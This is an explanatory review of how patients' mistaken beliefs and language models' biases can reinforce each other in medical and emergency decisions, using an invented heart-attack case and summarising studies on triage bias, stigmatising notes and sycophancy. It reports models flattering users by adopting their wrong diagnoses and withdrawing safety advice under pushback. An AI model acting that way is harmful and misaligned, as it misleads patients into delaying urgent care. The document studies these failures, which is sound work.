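# How user biases and language-model biases can reinforce each other in medical and emergency decisions

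## What the feedback loop is, and what would count as evidence for it

Patients and their relatives, bystanders, emergency call handlers and clinicians consult language models about symptoms, diagnoses and emergencies. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) cites a survey in which 17% of US adults used AI chatbots for health advice every month. Many users start from a mistaken belief, and the models have biases of their own. A feedback loop arises when a user's error changes the model's output and that output then changes the user's error. Several authors argue that medical mistakes can survive or grow in this way, because the user and the model confirm each other.

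### A man with chest pressure

In an invented example of the loop, a man in his late fifties is having a heart attack, which he feels as pressure behind the breastbone an hour after dinner. He has had acid reflux before and assumes he has it again, so he asks a chatbot what helps reflux after a heavy meal. The model suggests taking an antacid and staying upright for a few hours, which is sound advice for reflux. He takes the antacid, thinks he feels slightly better, and asks how long the tablets need to work. Both this question and the model's reply presuppose that he has reflux. He never mentions the ache in his left arm, because he is asking about his stomach. By midnight he is surer that it is reflux than he was at eight, and he decides to wait until morning.

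The human half of the feedback loop, in which people explain away symptoms and delay care, happens without any chatbot. In *Symptom Denial and Cultural Constraints*, a set of interviews with heart attack patients in China, one patient described days of pain as if the heart "was being squeezed" and had put it down to indigestion. Women interviewed for *Symptom recognition and treatment-seeking behaviors in women experiencing acute coronary syndrome* blamed acid reflux, among other things, and lost time on home remedies. The review *Pre‐Hospital Delay in STEMI*, which covers a severe type of heart attack, found that patients often attribute atypical symptoms such as nausea to the gut. In an Egyptian study, *Predictors of Delay in Seeking Health Care among Myocardial Infarction Patients*, patients who misread the nature of their pain had about nine times the odds of a prolonged delay (odds ratio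 8.98, 95% confidence interval 3.97 to 20.32). A late arrival at hospital with a chat log on the patient's phone therefore proves little about the model, because the patient might have waited anyway.

### The biases on each side

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from sound reasoning. One of the best known is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first judgement or piece of information encountered. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a patient who has a history of epilepsy and collapses. The heart tracing shows complete heart block, but the answer given is "seizure" because the epilepsy came first. Confirmation bias means seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. The paper's example resembles the case of the man with chest pressure. A patient has vomiting and upper abdominal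 pain that spreads to the left arm, and the answer given is gastritis because the arm pain is ignored. Diyasena and colleagues wrote these examples to classify a model's mistakes, but a tired doctor could make the same ones.

Sycophancy is a model bias, a tendency to agree with or please the user whether or not the user is right. For example, a model may suggest a blood clot in the lung, then drop the suggestion when the patient insists on a pulled muscle. The tendency is common. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier tests on seven model families, in which models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it as an opinion. Sycophancy can also be less obvious. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) notes in its review of the field that models accommodate a user's assumptions instead of challenging them.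 This happened to the man with chest pressure, who never disagreed with the model because neither of them raised the question of his heart.

The user contributes automation bias, which means accepting a machine's advice without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. For example, a radiologist might pass a scan because the software marked it clear, although a nodule is visible. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias worse, and that clinicians may check an AI output less carefully when it matches what they already suspect. In that situation, automation bias and confirmation bias both make the clinician more likely to accept the output.

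Social bias is a systematic difference in judgement that the case does not justify, based on race, sex, religion or another group trait. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an experiment in which 954 people, 438 of them clinicians, read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency. The man's race varied between summaries. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports that participants who received no advice decided without bias, while biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts.

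Researchers test for a cognitive bias by changing a suggestion, the order of presentation or the wording while keeping the patient the same. They test for a social bias by changing the patient's group while keeping the symptoms the same. One kind of bias can cause the other. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) describes how developers who take the cognitive shortcut of using the most easily available dataset end up with too few examples of some groups and a model that works worse for them.

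A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. For the man with chest pressure, it would include a heart attack and a lung clot as well as reflux. Triage sorts cases by urgency, and under-triage sends an urgent case to care that is too slow, such as a clinic appointment next week for this man. A vignette is a short written case, such as a paragraph telling his story, that researchers use to test people or models. Content steering occurs when a doctor adds "probably reflux, plan a trial of antacids" and the model adopts that diagnosis and plan more than it would have from the facts alone. This helps when the doctor is right. Inference-time reasoning is extra computation that a model spends working through a problem before it answers. Diyasena and colleagues compared two such settings of one model, a quick "Instant" mode and a slower "Thinking" mode.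 The slower setting gives the model more room to include other causes of the man's symptoms in its answer, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### The argument for a vicious circle

Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* that user and model biases can reinforce each other. Models sometimes fabricate information, which researchers call hallucination, and present it as fluently and confidently as they present anything else. This fluency invites automation bias. Users who know the subject can catch the errors, but those who don't are likely to miss them. Experts, however, are prone to overconfidence. A model could in principle correct this with critical feedback, but sycophancy makes it more likely to agree with them.

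The vicious cycle arises when neither the user nor the model is outright wrong. A user who feels competent asks a question based on an initial hypothesis. The model gives a selective answer, drawn mainly from what the user has just supplied. The user, prone to confirmation bias, takes the answer as support. Passerini and colleagues add reasons why this support can look stronger than it is. Users may overestimate how complete the evidence is because it took so little effort to get. They also cannot see which sources lie behind the answers, so they may count the same evidence several times. Looking back, they may forget how tentative the model's first outputs were and how unsure they themselves had been.

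The reflux conversation fits this account, since everything the man read was true. A formal model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) supports the idea that true information can still mislead. It simulates a user who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and a chatbot limited to true facts. The chatbot can still push the user towards confidence in a false belief by selecting facts that confirm it.

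Passerini and colleagues also describe forces that work against the feedback loop. Professionals in medicine and law often distrust models, and a few inconsistent answers can discourage a user from consulting one at all. Users who discount a model's advice will not become more confident because of it. Passerini and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to predict whether over-reliance or overconfidence will prevail in a given exchange. In their paper, a perspective, they bring together findings on the separate biases but do not measure the loop itself.

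Zuo and colleagues write that people commonly reach a clinic with a diagnosis of their own and favour evidence that fits it, and that models are highly sensitive to how a user frames a question. A model may then mirror the patient's misconception, "creating a feedback loop that strengthens erroneous self-diagnoses". Their simulation measured how a patient's belief affects the model's answers, but the patient was itself a language model instructed to hold its wrong belief to the end, so those answers could not strengthen or weaken the belief. The paper therefore argues that a model's advice reinforces the patient's belief but does not test this, and the same is true of the work of Passerini and colleagues.

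### Three routes for an error

The conversation route runs from one turn to the next. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) describes a possible loop in which the model's compliance strengthens the user's belief, the stronger belief shapes the next prompts, and the belief seems more legitimate with each round. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on chatbots and psychosis, contrasts this with a social media feed, where influence runs largely one way.

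Researchers have measured this route most directly outside medical decisions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had become delusional, and estimated how far each party influenced the other and itself. The people had strong but short-lived effects on the chatbot, while the chatbot had longer-lasting effects on them. The largest influence was the chatbot's on its own later messages. Something similar could happen to the man with chest pressure. If the first answer assumes he has reflux, it stays in the conversation and can influence the next answer, whether or not he repeats his belief. However, such logs cannot show what the 19 people would have believed without a chatbot, and the paper describes its evidence as consistent with amplification.

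The case-to-case route carries an error from one occasion to the next. Suppose the man survives and, some months later, tells his brother without consulting a model that chest pressure after a meal is nothing to worry about. Vicente and Matute showed the human part of this route in a simulated diagnostic task, in which volunteers who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the assistance ended. The loop closes only if the user also brings the acquired error back to a model as the premise of a new question.

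The records route is slower and involves people who never meet. A nurse writes "reflux" in the man's file because he said so, and developers later train a model on thousands of such files. Vicente and Matute point out that medical training data mostly record past human decisions, so a model trained on a systematic misdiagnosis will inherit it. *The Sociodemographic Biases in Machine Learning Algorithms* makes the same point about biased practice, which can return to the clinic as accepted decision support. Users' ratings are a more direct route into training. Developers commonly adjust models to human feedback, and Zuo and colleagues warn that patients with a mistaken belief may give high ratings to answers that confirm it.

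### Three tests

Evidence for a loop has to pass three tests, which have the same names from here on.

- **Input test:** the user's bias shifts the model's output, relative to neutral input about the same case.
- **Advice test:** the model's bias shifts the user's judgement, relative to no advice.
- **Loop test:** the final error exceeds both the error the user started with and the error of a person who decides alone.

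The input test is the easiest to run because it needs no human participants, but it is hard to decide what counts as "neutral". The man with chest pressure said he had reflux and also left out his aching arm. An experimenter who removes the reflux claim and restores the missing symptom has changed two things, and cannot tell which one affected the model's answer.

For the advice test, many experimenters ask people for a judgement, show them the advice and ask again. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used this design in a small study of disease screening, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. They point out that when the first judgement and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or kept their own opinion. This problem applies to mutual confirmation, because there the judgement and the advice agree. Researchers can avoid it by including a separate group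 that never sees any advice, as Vicente and Matute did.

The loop test requires two comparisons because errors also grow and shrink without a model. The invented figures below show how confident the man is, in per cent, that his chest pressure is reflux.

| Pattern | At the start | After deciding alone | After using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Maintenance | 70 | 50 | 70 |
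| Amplification | 70 | 75 | 90 |
| Growth without any effect of the model | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| Transmission from the model | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Transmission means that an error passes from one side to the other, as it did from the biased recommendations to the participants in the crisis hotline experiment. Maintenance means that an error persists where it would otherwise have been corrected. Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models*, write that human and model errors can "co-reinforce", and cite pathologists who more often kept a wrong estimate of the share of tumour cells when an AI recommendation matched it, although their estimates did not get worse. Amplification means that an error grows. In the table, amplification passes the loop test and maintenance fails it, though maintenance may still do serious harm to a man with a blocked artery.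 The table includes correction because von Felten and colleagues stress that an unbiased AI may reduce human bias, which is one reason they prefer the term "compound human-AI bias" to "bias amplification".

The last row of the table shows that passing the loop test alone does not prove a loop. Confidence of 40% exceeds both 10% figures, so the row passes, but the man may have received bad advice that his own belief did not influence. To show a loop, the input test and the advice test must also hold in the same exchanges as the growth. Combining results from separate studies is not enough, because real patients may doubt the answers of a model that changes its answers for a stubborn simulated patient. The psychologists Glickman and Sharot have come closer to meeting this requirement with experiments on judgements of emotion and motion.

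A medical trial of the conversation route could give the chest-pressure vignette to people who lean towards reflux. One group would decide alone, and another would talk freely with a model. A third would read advice that the same model had written from a neutral account of the symptoms, so that the participants' beliefs could not shape it. Everyone would state how sure they were of reflux and whether they would call an ambulance, both at the beginning and at the end. If the error grew most among those who talked freely, the exchange would be the likely cause.

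## Where the model's own biases come from, and how they return to medical records

A model can give biased advice even to a user who has no mistaken belief. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then fine-tune it with a smaller set of examples or with people's ratings of its answers. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces models' cognitive biases to pretraining and treats fine-tuning as something that can shift them. The wording of a question can then bring out a bias left by training.

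### Texts and records that contain human misjudgements

Medical texts contain the mistakes of the people who wrote them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes an experiment in which half of a sample of White medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who believed the claims rated a Black patient's pain lower. Similar claims also appear in models' answers. When Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about such misconceptions, five times each, every model gave some answers containing debunked race-based medicine, though not on every try.

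A record can also mislead when every entry in it is true. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used program for choosing patients who need extra care. The program treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Past spending on Black patients was lower, so they got lower risk scores than White patients who were no sicker. The program was a prediction model rather than a language model, and it turned a fixed set of data about each patient into a score.

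A study from Bordeaux shows that language models can also learn a bias from hospital records. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on emergency department data to assign the same urgency levels as the nurses. The data covered more than 480,000 entries to Bordeaux University Hospital between 2013 and 2021, according to *Cognitive biases in healthcare* (2025), a press release from Inserm, the French medical research institute. The researchers then changed the patient's sex in the notes, but not the symptoms, and had the model assign a new level. For women, the model rated about 5% of cases as less critical and 1.81% as more critical. For men, it rated 2.9% as less critical and 3.7% as more critical. The bias against women was stronger when the nurse was a woman or the patient reported more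 pain, and weaker when the nurse had more experience.

In a follow-up, *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), the same team estimated the net effect. Changing the patient's sex altered the predicted triage level in 8.4% of the Bordeaux records, but most of these changes cancelled each other out. The female version of a case was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 1.3). In US emergency records, the difference was 2.2 points. The average shift in Bordeaux was about 0.01 of a level on a five-level scale, which the researchers consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient.

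The follow-up also tested where the bias came from. A smaller model trained only on Bordeaux records, with no general pretraining, showed a similar asymmetry on one measure and a weaker one on another. The researchers conclude that the hospital data matter more than pretraining. They then deleted all mention of sex from the US records and retrained the model. The gap between male and female patients vanished, and the model agreed with the nurses as closely as before. These results don't show how the nurses behaved at the bedside, because the model learned only from what they wrote down. There is also no agreed standard for which level each patient should have received.

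Training on nurses' decisions can make a model less sensitive to a patient's background. Aljohani and colleagues tested ten freely downloadable models on children's triage. They added one fact to each case, such as a lack of insurance or the need for an interpreter, and instructed the models to ignore such facts. The added fact changed the urgency level assigned by the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 16.0% of the time, and 5.3% of the time after the researchers fine-tuned it on cases with nurse-assigned levels. Larger models and models with medical training were not reliably less affected by the added facts. This result is compatible with the one from Bordeaux, because a model can learn to ignore an extra line about insurance and still copy a bias in the way nurses graded the symptoms.

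### Training on human approval

Fine-tuning on people's ratings is a likely source of sycophancy. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters chose. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the language model learns to agree, even with users who are wrong.

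A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Reward models commonly use a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. Developers also set a parameter, β, that limits how far training moves the language model from its earlier behaviour. If training reaches its optimum, then for any two answers:

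new odds = old odds × (rater odds)^(1/β)

The man with chest pressure says that he has reflux. If the model was as likely to agree with him as to ask about his heart before this training, the old odds are 1. If 60% of raters prefer agreement, the rater odds are 60/40, or 1.5. With β at 0.2, the new odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the model agrees 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 98% of the time. The figures are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum, but the calculation shows how raters' mild preference for agreement can produce a sycophantic model.

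The same formula helps the man if 60% of raters prefer the question about his heart, so it matters who the raters are. A cardiologist would probably choose that question. The man might prefer the advice about antacids, because it answers what he asked.

### The wording of the question

Two questions with the same facts can get different answers. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with ten biases known from research on clinicians. For each bias they wrote a vignette in two versions that differed only in presentation. They then instructed GPT-4 to answer as 500 different clinicians, who varied in specialty, experience, sex and place of work. GPT-4 showed a strong bias in nine of the ten vignettes, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, a news report that gives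 these results:

| Bias | What GPT-4 answered | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | The treatment was inappropriate | 85% when the patient did badly | 0% when the patient did well |
| Framing | Recommends lung cancer surgery | 75% with survival figures | 12% with death figures |
| Primacy (order of facts) | Lists a lung clot as a possible cause | 100% when coughing blood comes first | 26% when chronic lung disease comes first |
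| Base-rate neglect | Correct probability of disease | 94% when the disease is common | 93% when it is rare |

Many of these effects were larger than in clinicians. The framing gap, for example, was 63 percentage points for GPT-4, compared with 34 points for physicians in earlier research. Hindsight bias could matter especially for medical records, because people who review an old case usually know how it ended.

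The exception was base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a screening test. If a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, a positive result means an 8% chance of having the disease when 1 person in 100 has it, and a 69% chance when 1 in 5 does. Clinicians struggle with this kind of calculation, but GPT-4 rarely got it wrong.

Gemini-1.0-Pro, the other model in the study, showed no framing effect for the lung surgery. When a vignette included pressure to order a test, the model became less likely to order it, whereas people usually become more likely to. Because the two models differed, a clinician who has learned to correct for one model's bias could make worse decisions with another.

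The 500 clinicians were one model given 500 sets of instructions, and each bias was tested with a single vignette. A figure such as 85% therefore shows how consistently GPT-4 reacted to one vignette, and is weak evidence of how often it would err in a clinic. Both models are several generations old.

In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested models of the same period by adding one misleading sentence to each of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. One such sentence presented a wrong answer as the diagnosis doctors make most often. GPT-3.5 answered 49.7% of the original questions correctly, but 23.9% when the added sentence suggested that most colleagues favoured a wrong answer. GPT-4 was more robust, and a sentence saying it had earlier been confident in the wrong answer lowered its accuracy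 by only 0.2%.

Later tests still find cognitive biases, though their size depends on the model and the bias. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), several models did worse on questions about HIV care when the wording favoured recent cases, common diagnoses or existing practice. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, on everyday decisions, most of them outside medicine. On average, the models gave biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models tended to do better, and more detail in the question usually helped, but it made one bias, overattribution, worse by up to 8.8%. Overattribution means blaming a person's character for something that circumstances could explain, as when a doctor calls a patient careless for missing appointments when the patient had no transport.

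On neutral exam questions, newer models make few errors of any kind. Diyasena and colleagues gave 193 questions from a British postgraduate exam to GPT-5.2, three times in each mode. The Instant mode got 94.8% right (30 errors) and the Thinking mode 97.2% (16 errors). Two reviewers sorted the errors by type and found that the Instant mode's were mainly misreadings of the question and availability bias, which the paper defines as favouring a diagnosis that is familiar or over-represented in the training data. The error counts are small, and the reviewers had to infer each bias from the model's explanation. The study also didn't test slanted versions of the questions, so it cannot show how much such wording would have changed GPT-5.2's answers.

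### Social bias in newer models

Tests on emergency cases give mixed results. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. Several of these differences mean more care, which can harm patients who don't need it.

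Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found that some models under-triaged women and others did not. They took more than 9,300 adult cases from US emergency records, changed the patient's sex and first name, and gave both versions to five models. The urgency level differed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and in 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. DeepSeek-V3.1 under-triaged the female version 2.15 times as often as the male version, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Two models treated the sexes about equally, and Nemotron-3-Super under-triaged the male version slightly more often.

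Some of these changes may be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. In their pain study, Young and Matthews cite a test of six models in which 2.5% to 23.7% of clinical actions changed when researchers repeated the same prompt. But noise should affect women and men equally, so it cannot explain a two-to-one ratio.

A comparison of women and men could have missed the bias in DeepSeek-V3.1, because its urgency levels matched later hospital admissions about equally well for both. The difference appeared only when the same patient's stated sex was changed. Changing that word alone was enough for DeepSeek-V3.1, while Gemini-3-Flash put women at a disadvantage only when the patient's name was changed too.

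Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on pain treatment, varying only the patient's race and sex, and found that these made little difference. Developers train models to respond carefully to explicit labels for race and sex, so the researchers expected that a first name might reveal a bias that a label would hide, but it did not. In the larger of their two experiments, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in rated pain was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less certain, since the smaller experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more. Depending on that choice, the same White man got the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers.

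The kind of decision may explain part of the disagreement. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models handled missing data in emergency triage better than older prediction methods did. It also examined biases that depend on sex and race together. In radiology, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It found ten instances in which a racial group had significantly lower diagnostic accuracy, and in four of them the group was Black patients. No significant differences remained when the models were prompted to reason step by step, but in *EQUITRIAGE* a similar prompt made four of the five models more sensitive to the patient's sex.

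Young and Matthews cite a triage audit that checked models against patients' actual outcomes. It found harmful changes in priority when the record mentioned psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but none for race, language or insurance. Details such as homelessness or substance use reach a model through clinicians' notes.

### From advice to record and back

The Bordeaux study covers only how bias passes from medical records to a model. For bias to return to the records, a nurse would have to accept the model's biased rating, and that rating would have to become part of the patient's file.

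In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on prediction systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and distinguished five types of feedback loop by what a decision changes. Their classification can be used to describe how bias passes from a model into medical records and back. The medical examples in the table are invented.

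| Loop | What the decision changes | Example from Pagan and colleagues | Possible medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Women stop going to a hospital that keeps sending them home |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | An untreated heart attack damages the patient's heart |
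| Feature | The data about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | "Non-urgent" in the file makes the next visit look less serious |
| Machine-learning model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan | Only patients who had a blood test can have a confirmed heart attack |
| Outcome | The result that the system tried to predict | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Patients with a poor predicted survival get less treatment and die |

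When a prediction model influences the medical records used to evaluate it and train new models, those records can hide its errors. Imagine that 100 women arrive with heart attacks and the model recommends a blood test for 80 of them. Doctors confirm those 80 heart attacks and send the other 20 women home with a diagnosis of reflux. If none of the 20 comes back, the records contain only 80 heart attacks, all flagged by the model. An evaluation against those records would find no missed cases, and a new model trained on them would associate the other 20 women's symptoms with reflux. The hospital can interrupt this loop by testing some patients whatever the model recommends, and by correcting the first diagnosis when a woman returns by ambulance.

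The outcome loop is harder to interrupt, because a wrong prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors give less treatment to patients with low survival scores, some patients who could have lived will die, and their deaths will make the scores look accurate. Correct records would not reveal the problem, since the patients did die. The loop is complete when developers use those deaths to train or test the next version of the model.

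Pagan and colleagues find that feedback loops can preserve, strengthen or even reduce a bias. They simulated a recommender system, so their results can't be used to estimate how quickly a clinical model would get worse. Their classification doesn't address language models specifically, although the same kinds of feedback loop could occur with them.

Language models add a faster version of the feature loop. They can read a patient's notes while producing an answer, so a biased note can affect the next piece of advice without any retraining. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) divides this language into blame, doubt about the patient's honesty and attacks on the patient's character, and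 reports that it skews models' decisions. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which even one stigmatising sentence moved models towards less aggressive treatment, and the effect grew with the amount of such language.

Labels last longer when clinicians copy them. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* notes that clinicians can copy terms such as "non-compliant" from one note to the next, where other care teams read them. Hospitals also use models to draft notes and summaries, and *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* argues that these drafts inherit the biases of the human notes on which the models trained. A model could therefore repeat a label from an old note in a new summary, and another model could treat that summary as new evidence. A clinician who reads the draft before signing it can delete the label, but automation bias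 makes careful reading less likely. The evidence supports separate steps of this loop: the labels are common, they persist, and they change models' advice. How much the drafting step adds depends on how often clinicians correct the drafts.

Patients' ratings can mislead developers because patients may give them before they have a diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues warn about these ratings but did not measure them. The man with chest pressure might rate the antacid advice highly that evening, and developers who train on his rating may never learn of the heart attack. Users who dislike being contradicted may also switch to another chatbot, much as the non-native speakers gave up on the voice assistant. The remaining ratings would then favour agreement even more.

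## How a patient's or bystander's belief changes the model's advice

A model that has learned to agree with its users will give bad advice when they are wrong. The man with chest pressure could mislead it by naming a diagnosis and saying little about the symptoms that don't fit, by adding that his wife thinks it is only heartburn, or by arguing when the model disagrees. Researchers have tested all these kinds of influence, often with another language model playing the patient.

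### A patient attached to a wrong diagnosis

Zuo and colleagues built simulated patients who held on to a wrong diagnosis. They used 1,273 multiple-choice cases from the US medical licensing exam, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. GPT-4o-Mini rated how plausible each wrong answer would be as a patient's explanation, and the top-rated one became the patient's belief. GPT-4o-Mini also played the patient, in two versions. The standard patient gave a full and balanced account. The biased patient believed the wrong answer from the start, emphasized the facts that seemed to support it, and played down the others without hiding them.

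The models did not see the exam text, so they had to learn about the case by talking to the patient. After three rounds of dialogue, each model chose one of the four answers. The researchers ran all the cases three times and averaged the accuracy. They tested six models in full and added o1-mini, which uses inference-time reasoning, for comparison.

| Model | Correct with standard patient | Correct with biased patient | Loss (percentage points) |
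|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 |

Every model scored lower with the biased patient, and the weaker models generally lost more. GPT-3.5 fell to 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Conversation alone did not cause the losses, since the six main models scored within 6 percentage points of their scores on the written exam question when they talked with the standard patient.

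Many of the errors matched the patient's belief. If a model's errors fell evenly on the three wrong answers, one third would match. The actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for GPT-3.5. Given the models' error rates, this means GPT-3.5 chose the patient's mistaken answer in about 61% of all consultations with the biased patient, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in about 16%.

One third is probably too low a benchmark, though. The patient believed the most plausible wrong answer, which a model might choose more often than the other two even without a biased patient. For the standard consultations, Zuo and colleagues recorded only whether the answer was right, so their data don't show how often models chose that wrong answer without a biased patient. The losses of accuracy don't depend on the benchmark and are enough on their own to pass the input test.

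The results are weaker evidence about current models and ordinary patients. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. The simulated patients used exam language, such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve", and never doubted their belief, whereas real patients may have only a vague suspicion. Zuo and colleagues therefore expect their figures to overestimate the effect in many everyday conversations. Because the belief was fixed, the study does not test how the model's advice affects the patient's belief. The researchers also tried several remedies, with mixed results.

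### The same symptoms with a different belief

The biased patient combined a stated belief with a slanted account of the facts, and either could have misled the models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* isolates the effect of the belief by keeping the facts the same. It also covers newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which powered the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT at the time of the study.

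The researchers rewrote 1,391 cases as patients' own accounts. Each of nine models read a whole case and listed the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a particular explanation for three more turns, without adding symptoms. The explanation was either a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, or an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome".

On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the diagnosis was a plausible alternative. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 10.7% of the conversations about plausible alternatives, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient named an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 2.8% of conversations, and the older Gemma-3-27B did so in half. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, still adopted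 26.2% of the invented diseases.

How often the models gave way also depended on how the simulated patient argued. They gave way most often, in 43.0% of conversations, when the patient claimed to have a rare condition that doctors had long dismissed. Other simulated patients cited websites or another chatbot's opinion. A patient who quotes one model's wrong answer to another model could therefore pass on the error.

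The study also included a patient who expressed mild doubt without suggesting a diagnosis. This patient changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients with a belief did, so much of the effect seems to be a reaction to disagreement itself. In the conversations about plausible alternatives, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time but adopted the patient's suggestion only 15.7% of the time. The rest of its changes were to a third diagnosis. Some of those changes may have been improvements, because many cases were hard enough that the first answer could easily have been wrong. But a patient who asks "are you sure?" and gets a new answer cannot tell whether the model has found a mistake or merely reacted to the question.

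### Pressure to withdraw a warning

In an emergency, the patient may care less about the diagnosis than about whether to go to hospital. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested how long models keep to safe advice when a user resists it. They wrote 600 conversations on 60 topics, including unsafe treatment, risky self-care and reluctance to seek urgent help. A physician checked the safe position for every case. Each conversation had five scripted user messages, which the researchers gave to 20 models under four sets of instructions.

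| Turn | What the user does | Answers that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks a question that contains the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites personal experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends or family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The first message already contained the unsafe belief, and most models answered it safely. The largest change came when the user first objected. *The Patient Is Always Right?* also found that most changes of diagnosis came at the patient's first objection. A test that stops after one question would miss these changes.

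At the third turn, 46.3% of the answers were noncommittal, so the dip there was not a return to safe advice. The types of pressure are hard to compare because the messages always came in the same order. Articles may persuade a model more than friends do, or a fourth message may have more effect than a third.

The averages cover 20 models, many of them small or old, and the models differed widely. GPT-5.4-Mini agreed with the unsafe belief in 21.9% of its answers, the lowest rate, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 66.1%. Even GPT-5.4-Mini agreed at least once in about half of its conversations. In one example, a user was taking two products that both contained acetaminophen (paracetamol), which risks an overdose. GPT-OSS-120B, which had been instructed to resist sycophancy, gave safe answers for three turns, then agreed with the user when the user cited outside evidence. Of the three groups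 of topics, models did worst on the one in which the user resisted urgent care.

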